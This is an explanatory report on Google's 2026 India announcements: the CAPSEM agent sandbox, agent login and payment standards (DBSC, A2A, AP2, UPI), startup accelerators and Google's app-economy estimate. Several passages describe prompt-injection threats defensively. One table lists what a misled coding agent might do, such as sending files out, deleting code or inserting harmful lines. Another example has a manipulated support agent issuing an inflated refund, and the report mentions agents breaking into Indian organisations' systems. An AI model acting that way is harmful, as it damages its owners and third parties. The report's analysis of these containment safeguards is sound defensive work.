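### A wait of a few seconds

CAPSEM's developers measured its speed on 29 May 2026, using a Linux server with an Intel Xeon processor, 16 logical cores and 63 gigabytes of memory. The table shows averages from CAPSEM's *Performance Results*, except for the boot time, which the project gives as an approximate total.

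| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Boot the guest until it accepts commands | about 0.58 seconds |
| Create and boot a temporary virtual machine | 2.24 seconds |
| Run a very short command in a running machine | 0.024 seconds |
| Block a web request | 0.019 seconds |
| Delete the machine | 0.17 seconds |

The 2.24 seconds include booting. Farhan would wait about that long at the start of each session before the agent began to load. Gemini CLI took another 3.1 seconds to start in the same tests, so the agent would be the slower part. If he started ten sessions a day, the virtual machines would add about 22 seconds of waiting.

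The 19 milliseconds for a blocked request include starting the small program that made it. CAPSEM's own check and reply took less than 1 millisecond. An agent often waits several seconds for its language model to choose the next step, so Farhan wouldn't notice the delay.

The effect on allowed requests is less clear. Fetching Google's home page through the proxy took a median of 54 milliseconds, but the developers didn't publish the time without the proxy. A test download ran at 17.9 megabytes a second. A 1-gigabyte file would take 56 seconds at that speed, which could feel slow to someone with a fast office connection.

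A programmer can also set up one machine and copy it, so that several agents each try a different repair. Copying took 0.12 seconds, but starting the copy took 1.5 seconds, longer than the project's target of 1.2. All of these figures are for a server with plenty of memory, and none are for a Mac. An older laptop running five agents at once would probably be slower.

### How far "fully protected" goes

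The project's own security documents describe more limited protection than Google does when it says the wider system stays "fully protected". They exclude attacks by other programs on the host, so if Farhan's laptop already has a virus, CAPSEM won't protect him from it. They also exclude hardware side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from clues such as small differences in timing. The project leaves those to the makers of processors and operating systems. CAPSEM also isn't designed to stop an agent from crashing its own virtual machine, because the user can start another.

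These exclusions are sensible, and most security products have similar ones. The bigger problem with "fully protected" is that an agent can do harm without leaving the virtual machine, by using access its owner gave it.

| What a misled agent tries to do | What happens under CAPSEM |
|---|---|
| Read Farhan's other projects | It can't, unless he has put them in the shared folder |
| Send the settings file to an unknown site | CAPSEM blocks the request and records it |
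| Send the file to a site that Farhan allows | The request goes through, unless a narrower rule blocks it |
| Delete the project's code | The code is gone, but copies from the past hour remain |
| Add a harmful line to the app | The line stays in the code, and runs wherever Farhan installs the app |
| Order a refund through an allowed payment service | The request goes through, unless a narrower rule blocks it |

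The harmful line is a worry because a coding agent writes code for people to run elsewhere. The shared folder makes it easy for Farhan to open the finished app on his laptop, where none of CAPSEM's restrictions apply. He should read the changes and run the first tests inside the virtual machine.

A month after the Bengaluru event, Google staff members Saboo and Dong (2026) warned in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that traditional perimeter security can't show how an agent behaves internally, even when the agent can issue refunds or change a database. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes their example, an open-source customer support agent. Its designers assume that someone could manipulate the agent, and they put safeguards outside the model to verify what it does.

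At the lunch company, a customer might write in a complaint that the rules entitle him to ₹80,000 for a cold ₹180 meal. If the support agent accepted this claim, it would send a correctly formed refund request to the company's usual payment service. CAPSEM could block all refunds, or hold each one until a person approved it, but its network rules don't include what the customer paid. The refund system has that information and could refuse any amount above the price of the order.

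CAPSEM protects the wider system against much of what could go wrong on Farhan's laptop, as the blocked upload shows, but it does not protect the system "fully". Google cited no independent test of the software, and a company that handles medical or financial records should want one.

### Sandboxes for thousands of agents

CAPSEM suits one programmer with a few agents. A startup that runs agents for its customers may need thousands at once on rented servers. Google has a separate open-source tool for this, Agent Sandbox. It works with Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs across many servers.

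On Google's paid Kubernetes service, Agent Sandbox isolates agents with gVisor, a Google program. gVisor handles most of an agent's operating system requests itself, so few reach the server's kernel. It isolates agents more than an ordinary container does, without needing a complete virtual machine for each one.

Starting thousands of sandboxes could be slow, so the operator can keep a pool of them running, and the system assigns one when a customer arrives. Google Cloud says this takes less than a second and can cut the wait by up to 90%. That time isn't directly comparable to CAPSEM's 2.24 seconds, which is how long it takes to create a machine from nothing. Idle sandboxes also cost money. If the lunch company kept 50 ready for the midday rush, it would pay for them at 4 a.m. too, unless it shrank the pool overnight.

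Many agents also spend most of their time idle, for example while a customer decides what to order. Google's newer Agent Substrate project, which builds on Agent Sandbox, moves agents on and off the servers as they become active or idle. Google Cloud says it is meant for a future with tens or hundreds of millions of agents.

Google introduced another option five days before the Bengaluru event. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) describes a way to run AI-written code on Cloud Run, a service that lets customers run programs without managing servers. The sandbox keeps the code apart from the customer's main application, data and passwords. A startup might reasonably use CAPSEM while writing its product and one of the cloud sandboxes once the product has customers.

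### An old project with few known users

CAPSEM's code was already public when Google said in July that it was "open-sourcing" the tool. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates the project's GitHub page to September 2025 and lists a licence that lets anyone use and change the code, even commercially. The developers published a version with signed installation files on 15 May 2026, according to Capsem's *v1.1* (2026). The July announcement brought the tool to the attention of Indian startups.

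Few people seem to have been using CAPSEM before then. In May 2026 the project had 39 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow, and six forks, which are copies that others had made to work on. These are poor measures of use, since anyone can install CAPSEM without starring it, but popular developer tools have thousands of stars. Google named no startup that had adopted CAPSEM, and no reports of Indian users seem to have appeared by early December.

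In May, the project's introduction said that CAPSEM "is not an official Google project", that Google did not support it, and that it came without any warranty. Google's researchers often attach such notices to code they release, but a founder who read only the July announcement would reasonably expect Google to support the product. If a fault in CAPSEM stopped the lunch company's programmers from working, the company might have to fix it itself or wait for volunteers to do so.

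CAPSEM needs a Mac with one of Apple's own processors, or a computer running Debian or Ubuntu, two versions of Linux. Windows support was still only planned in the spring, so startups that use Windows can't easily run it, and a small company is unlikely to replace its laptops just to use a sandbox.

By the end of 2026, Indian companies had more reason to think about containing AI agents. An incident during the testing of Gemini became public in September. In October, CERT-In disclosed that AI companies' agents had broken into Indian organisations' systems, and in November it issued guidance on AI agents.

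CAPSEM could not have protected those organisations by itself, because they weren't running the agents. A sandbox has to surround the agent, so the company that runs the agent has to install it and set strict rules. The lunch company can use CAPSEM to keep Farhan's agent out of other people's systems, but protecting its own systems from outside agents takes the same measures that stop human intruders, such as installing security updates promptly, using a separate password for each system and having someone read the logs.

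## Standards for agents that log in and pay

A sandbox such as CAPSEM controls what an agent can reach from its owner's laptop. An agent that shops also has to deal with other companies' websites, agents and payment systems. In July 2026 Google promoted three standards for this, which anyone can use. Device Bound Session Credentials protect logins from theft, Agent2Agent lets agents from different companies work together, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a buyer has allowed an agent to buy. In India, though, most everyday digital payments go through a national network whose operator is designing its own rules for agents.

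### A login that stays on one computer

Suppose Nandini, who runs a café in Kochi, logs in to a wholesaler's website with her password and a code from her phone. The site gives her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends with every request so that she doesn't have to log in again. The wholesaler treats anyone who has the cookie as Nandini. If malware copies it from her computer, a thief can load it into a browser in another city and order ₹90,000 worth of coffee on her account. As Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials*, the thief doesn't need her password or the code, because she has already entered them.

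Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) tie Nandini's login to her computer. When she logs in, her browser creates two matching keys. It sends the public key to the wholesaler and stores the private key as securely as the computer allows, preferably in a security chip that never releases it. The wholesaler then issues cookies that expire quickly, perhaps after ten minutes. To get a new one, the browser has to use the private key to sign a random challenge from the wholesaler. The thief can't renew the stolen cookie because he doesn't have the private key.

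Google said this makes stolen cookies "instantly useless", but a copied cookie would still work until it expired. DBSC also can't help while the malware is on Nandini's computer. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) acknowledges that any program running under her account could probably sign with the key. An AI agent that obeyed a planted instruction while using her browser could probably do the same, so DBSC doesn't replace a sandbox.

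DBSC does not appear to be a finished standard yet, although Google called it an "open W3C standard". W3C, the main standards body for the web, published it on 21 August 2025 as a First Public Working Draft, the first formal stage. W3C warns that publication doesn't imply endorsement and that people should cite the draft only as work in progress. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, more accurately calls DBSC a "proposed web standard".

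Chrome is the only browser that supports DBSC, on Windows and macOS, according to Helme's *Introducing dbsc.dev*. Helme doesn't mention phones, which most Indians use to go online. Websites can also implement it incorrectly. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults his company found that silently turned protected logins back into ordinary ones. The wholesaler should therefore test its system by copying a cookie to a second computer and trying to use it there after it expires.

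### How one agent finds another

Nandini now asks her AI agent to find a new coffee grinder. The wholesaler has its own agent, which answers questions about stock and prices. Agent2Agent (A2A) gives the two agents a common format, even if different companies built them on different models.

Her agent needs the wholesaler's web address, which it might get from an ordinary search. It then finds an agent card, a short file describing the wholesaler's agent, at a fixed location on the site. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include a name, a description, a list of skills and an address for requests. It can also include instructions for how other agents prove their identity.

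Nandini's agent then sends a message asking for the price of a steel grinder. The wholesaler's agent opens a task with its own ID, which her agent can use to check progress or cancel. A2A calls the finished product, such as a written quotation, an artifact. The rest of A2A mostly covers how to transmit these four things, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Neither agent has to reveal its instructions or reasoning, so the wholesaler can keep its lowest acceptable price secret, but Nandini's agent can't check how the wholesaler's agent arrived at its offer. A card also doesn't prove that a shop is honest, because a digital signature is optional and a fraudulent shop could sign its card too.

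Google gave the A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. According to Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)*, the Agentic AI Foundation there now hosts both A2A and MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

### Buying a grinder with AP2

A2A can get Nandini a quotation, but the wholesaler also needs evidence that she agreed to pay. Google launched AP2 for this in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, as PYMNTS reported in *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had separate signed records for the buyer's request, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2, from April 2026, combines them into two "mandates", one for the goods and one for the payment. Each mandate starts as a set of conditions, when it is "open", and becomes "closed"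 when the agent applies it to a specific purchase.

Suppose that on Tuesday evening Nandini tells her agent to buy the steel grinder by card if the price falls below ₹7,500. Under the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The one for goods names the grinder, the quantity and the wholesaler. The one for payment sets the ₹7,500 limit. Both contain an expiry time and the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
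2. A screen run by ordinary software, not a language model, shows Nandini the conditions. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
3. At 2 a.m. on Thursday the price drops to ₹7,400. The agent fills a basket, and the wholesaler signs a record of the item, the price and the terms.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed basket, a short code that would change if anyone altered the basket.
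5. Nandini's digital wallet compares the payment with her conditions and releases a payment token for this purchase only.
6. The wholesaler compares the basket with her conditions, and its payment company checks the payment mandate and charges ₹7,400. Both issue signed receipts.

The ₹7,500 limit is in the payment mandate, which under AP2 is meant for the wallet and payment companies. This is sensible, because a shop that knew the limit might charge the full amount.

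AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. If a planted instruction made the agent try to spend ₹9,000, the wallet would reject the payment. But if Nandini had approved two grinders, a fake review could still steer the agent to the worse one. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says only that her conditions limit the possible damage.

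An agent could also buy twice, because the limit applies to each payment. After signing one purchase, the agent must not sign another under the same mandate unless it receives a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 lets wallets and payment companies block duplicates but doesn't require them to. Wallets should block them anyway, since a faulty agent may ignore the rule against signing twice.

### When the wrong grinder arrives

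If a plastic grinder arrives instead of the steel one, the wholesaler or the agent can supply the goods mandate and its receipt, and the wallet or the payment company can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. An investigator checks the signatures, recalculates the hashes to confirm that the records belong together, and compares them.

| Nandini's conditions | Signed basket | Probable mistake |
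|---|---|---|
| Steel only | Steel | The wholesaler sent the wrong item |
| Steel only | Plastic | The agent chose wrongly, and the wholesaler didn't check |
| Steel or plastic | Plastic | None under AP2, though Nandini may have wanted steel |

In the third and hardest case, Nandini may have asked for steel and then approved a screen that listed both without reading it properly. The mandates would prove that she approved the list, but not that she understood it.

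AP2 supplies evidence for disputes, but card networks, banks and courts decide who gets the money back. That evidence may not be fully independent, because AP2 lets one company provide the agent, the approval screen and the wallet. In one of its set-ups, the agent's maker signs the mandate on the customer's behalf. If Nandini later denied approving the purchase, that company would be vouching for its own agent.

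The AP2 specification lets the buyer set the spending limit and has no fixed cap, although Google's July post described AP2 as a way to make payments "under $100" secure. AP2's worked example is a $199 pair of shoes with a limit of $200, and another example allows $1,000 for concert tickets. Google may have had India in mind when it mentioned $100, because one of the main tools for payments by agents there has a limit of about $105.

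### How Indians approve a payment

That tool is part of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) reports that UPI handled 24.51 billion payments worth ₹29.82 trillion in August 2026. That is an average of about ₹1,200 each.

To pay a shop, a customer usually scans its QR code and enters a PIN. The bank has already linked the account to the customer's phone, so a thief would need both the phone and the PIN. Under Reserve Bank of India directions in force since April 2026, most digital payments need at least two authentication factors, such as the phone and the PIN. For online payments, at least one factor has to produce a proof unique to that payment. If a bank breaks these rules and a customer loses money, the bank has to refund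 the loss in full.

If an agent buys a grinder at 2 a.m., its owner may be asleep and unable to enter a PIN. Indian trials therefore have the owner approve payments in advance, using two UPI features. UPI Circle lets an account holder give someone else, or an agent, permission to pay from the account. Reserve Pay sets money aside for several later payments. Banks limit the reserved amount to about ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, as Apetrei (2026) reports in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*. Nandini could reserve ₹7,500 on Tuesday evening, and the agent could spend it on Thursday.

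NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payment company Razorpay began testing purchases through ChatGPT in October 2025. The online grocer Bigbasket was among the first shops, and Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank took part, according to Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments*. FF News reported in *NPCI Showcases Live Demonstration of Agentic AI-based IoT Payments with UPI* (2025) that NPCI demonstrated purchases through AI platforms such as Gemini the same month. By February 2026, NPCI was also testing grocery and food orders through Anthropic's Claude, Patil (2026) reported in *NPCI, Anthropic test AI-driven shopping pilot using UPI payments*.

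In June 2026, the Indian company Pine Labs launched P3P, a protocol for UPI payments that the customer authorises once in advance. Its first user was Gullak, a platform where an agent can buy digital gold when the price reaches the customer's target, the news agency ANI reported in *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026).

NPCI planned to launch the Unified Agentic Protocol, a national system, at a Mumbai conference on 10 September 2026. Late the night before, it told the industry that the launch was off, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The protocol needs the Reserve Bank's approval, and NPCI expected to spend the next few months working on user protection and on who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. It does not appear to have launched the protocol by early December.

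In November the Reserve Bank proposed adding a human check to some payments by having a "trusted person" approve online transfers, and it reportedly dropped an earlier plan for a compulsory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Such a check could protect people from fraudsters who pressure them to pay quickly, but applying it to small purchases would remove much of the convenience of an agent.

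### Does AP2 fit India?

AP2 can work with any type of payment, and one example in its documentation names a UPI account. But its sample programs use cards and x402, a separate payment protocol, and the documentation lists bank transfers such as UPI among the protocol's future plans.

The two systems could complement each other. Reserve Pay would hold Nandini's ₹7,500, while AP2 would record that she meant it for one steel grinder. NPCI's protocol would also register and verify agents, which AP2 leaves to others. The main obstacle is legal, because a fingerprint that AP2 accepts on a mandate does not automatically satisfy the Reserve Bank's rules.

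In its July post, Google did not name any Indian company that uses AP2, and the accounts of the Indian trials describe UPI Circle and Reserve Pay instead. Use outside India was also limited. Lumar's *AP2*, a guide for website owners, described adoption as "early pilots" in late July.

AP2 also has several rivals:

| Protocol | Developer | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P3P | Pine Labs | In use on UPI since June |
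| Unified Agentic Protocol | NPCI | On hold in September |
| RuPay Agentic Protocol | NPCI | In development for RuPay, India's own card network |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | In development for cards |
| Agent Pay Acceptance Framework | Mastercard | In development for cards |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Covers purchases through assistants such as ChatGPT |

These protocols overlap but are not interchangeable. Mastercard, for instance, has its own framework but also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a record of a buyer's permission that is compatible with AP2. A small Indian shop is unlikely to build support for six protocols, so it will probably accept whichever ones its payment company supports.

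### Who pays for mistakes and who controls the rules

In India, liability may depend on whether Nandini's approval on Tuesday counts as authentication for the payment on Thursday. If it does, the bank has followed the rules, and she may bear the cost of a bad purchase. If it doesn't, the bank may owe her a full refund even though the agent stayed within her limit. No bank would want to handle millions of such payments without knowing the answer, so NPCI's delay seems reasonable. NPCI plans a liability framework but has not published it. A fair framework would make a company pay if it skipped a required check, and give buyers a short period to return things their agents bought within the limits.

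The standards are open for anyone to read and use, but influence over them is uneven. All three editors of the DBSC draft work for Google, which also makes the only browser that supports it. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. Nawrocki (2026) argues in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps keep Google deeply involved in payments by agents. But Google can no longer decide AP2's future alone. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 as a starting point that the alliance's members will evaluate and develop, so the final standard may differ from the version Google promoted in Bengaluru.

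Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that will do this work. Their cards compete with NPCI's RuPay and, for many purchases, with UPI. NPCI could join the group and argue for India's needs, but it has good reason not to let UPI depend on rules written under its competitors' leadership. One of Business Standard's unnamed sources said "India needs its own protocol for payments". If NPCI builds one, making it compatible with AP2's mandates would benefit Indian shops, because a foreign customer's agent could then buy from them without a separate system.

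## Support for startups and the estimate of India's app economy

Google wants Indian startups to build on its models and tools, so it offers them training, technical advice, investment and introductions to customers, as well as free software such as CAPSEM. In July 2026 it presented three accelerators, which are fixed-length mentoring programmes for groups of startups. The same announcement included an estimate that the Android operating system and Play, Google's app store, generated ₹5.3 lakh crore (₹5.3 trillion) in India in 2025.

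### From first lessons to large customers

Google describes its support for startups as "full-stack", a programmer's term for working on every part of a system. For example, two engineers in Coimbatore who want to build software that spots crooked seams in shirts could take classes at Google's AI Startup School, spend a day planning the product with Google engineers, and apply to an accelerator once the software works. Google could later introduce them to clothing companies abroad.

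| Programme | What a startup gets | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Startup School, with two government startup bodies | Training | More than 35,000 people so far |
| Sprints | One day of design work with Google engineers | No figure given |
| Hyderabad hub, with the incubator T-Hub | Technical advice | 100 startups |
| Atoms AI Cohort, with the investment firm Accel | Money, computing and advice | 5 startups |
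| Google for Startups Accelerator: India | Three months of mentoring | 20 startups |
| Google Play Accelerator India | Three months of help with apps and games | 20 startups |
| Market Access Program | Introductions to large companies | No figure given |

The main accelerator accepted 20 of about 2,500 applicants (Farish CV, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 cohort of Google for Startups Accelerator*). They include Adalat AI, which automates clerical work in Indian courts, and Jidoka, which uses cameras to inspect goods in factories. Google takes no shares in the companies. The programme began about two weeks before the Bengaluru event and was due to end in October with a Demo Day, when founders present their products to investors.

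The Play accelerator also takes no equity. *Announcing the 2026 cohort of Google Play Accelerator India* (Ravindranath, 2026) lists members including Kisanwala, which rents out farm machinery, and Swipe, which helps small businesses send invoices. The third accelerator, run by Google DeepMind for the Asia-Pacific region, is for environmental projects and accepts research teams and non-profits as well as startups.

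Startups seeking investment can apply to Google's joint programme with Accel, which is aimed at founders in the earliest stage of building a company, according to eWeek's *Google and Accel Launch New AI Startup Program in India* (2025). Google and Accel chose five startups from more than 4,000 applications. Each can get up to $2 million, half from Accel and half from Google's AI Futures Fund, according to Entrepreneur India's *Accel Atoms and Google’s AI Futures Fund Announce AI Cohort 2026* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Google & Accel's Atoms 2026 Cohort* (2026) reported that about 70% of the rejected applications were "wrappers", which added a chatbot or similar feature to existing software. The winners aren't all based in India. *The Next Chapter of Intelligence* (Swaroop, Kirani and Silber, 2026) describes teams from Singapore to Silicon Valley.

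### What Google gets in return

The Accel programme also gives each startup up to $350,000 in credits for Google's computing services, according to Accel. Spread evenly over a year, the full amount would cover about $29,000 of computing a month. After that, a startup that still needed as much computing would have to pay Google for it, and its engineers would already have written their software around Google's services. In a Google post, Jonathan Silber, director of the AI Futures Fund, said the fund was helping Indian innovation to "be built responsibly on Google's most advanced AI models". Google may also profit directly from its investment if one of the five companies succeeds.

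This can still benefit the founders, since expert advice and computing are expensive. Preeti Lobana of Google India said the main accelerator was "cementing the sovereign capabilities" that India's AI programme needs, according to Entrepreneur India's *Proxgy, OnFinance Among 20 Startups in Google’s 2026 India Accelerator* (2026). That description is odd, because Google is encouraging these companies to build on its own technology.

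### Do accelerators make startups succeed?

Google's accelerators have supported 277 Indian startups in ten years, and Google says 94% of them, or about 260, are still building and growing. It doesn't define what counts as building and growing, so the figure might include a company that has dropped its first product and lost most of its employees. Startups that joined last year have also had little time to fail.

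The figure also reflects how Google picks its startups. Suppose that 100 of the 2,500 applicants each have a 95% chance of surviving for five years without any help, while the others have a 50% chance. If Google picked 20 of those 100 and taught them nothing, about 19 would probably survive. The accelerator could then advertise a 95% survival rate, far above the average for all applicants, even though it had made no difference.

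Researchers get around this by comparing startups that just won a place with those that just missed one. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee did this for Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator that scored its applicants. Money and office space alone had no detectable effect on the startups, but those that also got business training and regular meetings to discuss their progress did better. Benjamin Hallen, Susan Cohen and Christopher Bingham made a similar comparison in the United States in *Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* (2020), and found that some accelerators sped up startups' growth, mainly through what the founders learned.

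These results make it plausible that Google's mentoring helps, even without cash. But survival may be the wrong measure, because a founder who abandons a bad product early can start on a better one. Sandy Yu's *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (2020) found that startups in American accelerators closed earlier and more often than similar ones outside, apparently because their founders learned sooner whether an idea would work.

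Google could test its own programme by tracking the 20 startups that narrowly miss a place each year. One year's group would be too small to show a modest benefit, but ten years of groups would include several hundred companies. The Market Access Program is meant to find customers for its members, so their sales would be a better measure of its success than the $200 million Google says current members have raised from investors.

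### STAN's moderation figures

STAN, an Indian gaming and social platform, uses Gemini to check users' conversations for abuse. Google says the system processed more than 200,000 hours of speech in local languages, increased the amount of moderation 14-fold, cut errors by 90% and raised user retention by 23%. Google has a financial interest in STAN through its AI Futures Fund, which invested in the company in 2025.

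If "coverage" means the share of audio checked, a 14-fold increase means that STAN was checking at most about 7% of its audio before. A large improvement is therefore believable, since software can check conversations that a small team of moderators would never reach. The fall in errors is harder to interpret. Suppose STAN used to check 100 hours a day and made 10 mistakes. If it now checks 1,400 hours and makes a tenth as many mistakes per hour, it makes 14 a day, which is more than before. Google also doesn't say whether the errors were abuse that the system missed or innocent users it punished, and a platform can reduce one kind by allowing more of the other.

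The retention figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it could also reflect other changes over the same period. If 30% of new users used to return after a month, a 23% increase would raise that to about 37%. Some of the extra users might have stayed because of a new game, a cricket tournament or friends who had joined. India also banned online games played for money in August 2025, which may have sent players to other platforms. STAN could isolate the effect of moderation by introducing it in a random half of its voice rooms and comparing them with the rest for a month.

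### Who estimated ₹5.3 lakh crore, and how

Google credited its app-economy figure to "a third-party evaluation" without naming the evaluator, which was almost certainly Public First, a British consultancy. Public First's *Google Play & Android 2024 Impact and Contributions for India* gave the previous year's figure, ₹4 lakh crore, and the passages that Entrepreneur India quotes from the new report match its reports on other Asian countries for 2025. Public First wrote the earlier Indian report "for Google". According to a disclaimer, Google had supplied no additional data and did not endorse the estimates.

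Telangana Today reported growth of 28% from 2024, but an increase from 4 to 5.3 would be 32.5%. Both could be right if Public First rounded the earlier figure down from about 4.14. Public First also calculated the 2024 figures in dollars, so growth could look faster in rupees if the rupee fell.

The method appears in Public First's *Impact of Play and Android EMEA Modelling and polling methodologies* (2026), which covers Europe and Turkey. It adds up six kinds of revenue, counting Play's own sales in full and multiplying the national totals for the other five by Android's share of the country's phones. If Indians spent ₹100 crore on taxis booked by app and 95% of phones ran Android, the method would attribute ₹95 crore to Android.

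India's estimate probably followed the same method. The table shows what it would include for Kavita, an imaginary Android user in Jaipur.

| Kavita's spending in a year | Amount | Kind of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A new phone | ₹15,000 | Smartphones |
| Calls and data | ₹3,600 | Mobile networks |
| Clothes and household goods bought online | ₹20,000 | E-commerce |
| Taxis and meal deliveries | ₹6,000 | Gig economy |
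| A video subscription | ₹1,200 | Digital media |
| Extra lives in a game | ₹200 | Play |
| Total | ₹46,000 | |

Only the last purchase, 0.4% of her spending, has to go through Google's shop. The proportions in the Indian estimate are even more lopsided. Indian publishers earned ₹690 crore from overseas customers through Play in 2025:

₹690 crore ÷ ₹5,30,000 crore = 0.13%

Entrepreneur India says this was more than twice what they earned at home, so their domestic earnings were below ₹345 crore. The two amounts together are less than 0.2% of the total.

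Foreign publishers' sales in India also account for little of the estimate. Indians spent more than $300 million on in-app purchases in the first quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard (2026). At that rate, they would spend about $1.2 billion in a year, or 2% of the estimate. Nearly all of the ₹5.3 lakh crore must therefore come from phones, network charges, shopping, media and services such as taxis.

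Public First's British report, *The UK's Mobile Gateway*, gives separate figures for developers and the wider mobile economy. It says that Play and Android generated £770 million for developers and "helped anchor" a wider mobile economy worth £104 billion, making the developers' share 0.7%. Google's Indian announcement combined the two into a single sum for "app publishers and the wider Indian economy".

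### What would India lose without Android?

The estimate doesn't measure Android's effect, because much of the spending would continue without Android. Kavita would still need clothes and taxis if her phone ran another operating system. Android did let manufacturers sell cheap phones without writing their own operating system, and many Indians first went online on one of these phones. Its effect could be large, but it is surely much smaller than all the money people spend using their phones.

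Some money may also be counted twice. If Kavita buys her phone from an online shop, the sale could appear under both smartphones and e-commerce, and Public First doesn't mention correcting for this in its description of its method. The total is revenue, so it isn't comparable to India's national income. Part of Kavita's ₹15,000 pays for foreign chips, which add nothing to Indian production.

Even developers' direct earnings are uncertain. Access Partnership, another consultancy, estimated that Indian developers earned ₹4,300 crore through Play in 2023. This is more than four times the maximum implied by the 2025 figures, even though downloads of Indian apps have grown quickly. The two estimates probably measure different things.

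Downloads are better evidence of progress. People downloaded Indian developers' apps 1,080 crore (10.8 billion) times in 2025, up 50% from 2024, and overseas downloads almost doubled to 230 crore. But Indian publishers earned only about ₹3 for each overseas download. Singapore's publishers earned about 12 times as much, judging by the figures in Public First's *Singapore’s Digital Gateway* (2026). India also dropped from second to third in the number of active developers on Google Play, and the share of its developers with users abroad fell from 79% to 72%.

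### The 39 lakh jobs

According to the estimate, Play has created 39 lakh (3.9 million) "direct, indirect and spillover" jobs in India. A programmer who writes an Android game has a direct job, and the accountant who does the studio's books has an indirect one. Spillover jobs, such as a cook's job at a restaurant near the studio, depend on the money these workers spend. In the 2024 report, spillover jobs also included 8 lakh (800,000) jobs in phone factories.

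Public First's European method starts with online job advertisements. It finds the share that mention app development, applies this share to the country's whole workforce, multiplies by Android's market share, and then applies a "3:1 multiplier" to include the wider jobs. As an illustration, suppose that 0.2% of Indian job advertisements mention apps and that India has 60 crore workers. If the multiplier means three jobs in total for each developer, the result would be:

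60 crore × 0.2% × 95% × 3 = about 34 lakh jobs

This method suits Germany better than India, where a large share of workers are farmers, labourers or small traders who would never find work through an online advertisement. If the 0.2% applied only to the fifth of workers in jobs that employers advertise online, the estimate would fall to about 7 lakh. Public First may have adjusted for this in its Indian estimate, but the total would still depend heavily on the multiplier, and it doesn't measure how many of these people would otherwise have been out of work.

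### Can AI make developers 33% more efficient?

The report also estimated that AI tools could make Indian developers 33% more efficient "each year", and Google said this would help them earn more. The same percentage appears in Public First's reports on Singapore, Japan and Indonesia. The last column of the table shows the value of the gain divided by 33%.

| Country | Gain in efficiency | Yearly value per developer | Yearly pay this implies |
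|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 33% | $24,000 | about $73,000 |
| Japan | 33% | $11,000 | about $33,000 |
| Indonesia | 33% | $860 | about $2,600 |

The values differ because developers' pay differs. Public First divided developers' work into coding, testing, documentation and coordination, and assumed that AI would save a certain share of the time on each. For example, if coding took 40% of a developer's time and AI halved it, the developer would save 20% of the working week. Savings of 7.5% from testing, 4% from documentation and 1.5% from coordination would bring the total to 33%. If AI saved only a fifth of the coding time, the total would fall to 21%. "Each year" must mean that the developer saves the same amount of time every year, because the method produces a single gain and doesn't compound it.

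Public First's reports on Japan and Indonesia give lower figures for the time saved. The research firm Kantar surveyed 100 Play developers who use Google's AI tools in each country. Developers in Japan reported saving 7.6 hours a week (*Japan’s Digital Gateway*, 2026) and those in Indonesia 7.4 hours (*Indonesia’s Digital Gateway*, 2026), or about 19% of a 40-hour week.

Developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI, randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. They were working on large projects they knew well, where an AI assistant helps less.

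Other trials found that AI made developers more productive. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers benefited most. The study used tools from 2022 and 2023, which could do much less than current coding agents.

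In February 2026, METR reported newer estimates that AI cut task times by about 18% for developers from its first study and about 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had refused to submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

A saving of 33% is therefore believable for many developers by late 2026, and may be too low for someone building a simple new app. Developers won't necessarily earn more, since their rivals have the same tools. According to the report, 54 crore Indian adults are interested in "vibe coding", or describing an app and letting AI write it. If 1% of them did so, 54 lakh people would be making apps, most of them competing for the same users' time. By comparison, the 2024 report gives a figure of about 10 lakh developer jobs.

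### The dispute over Play's fees

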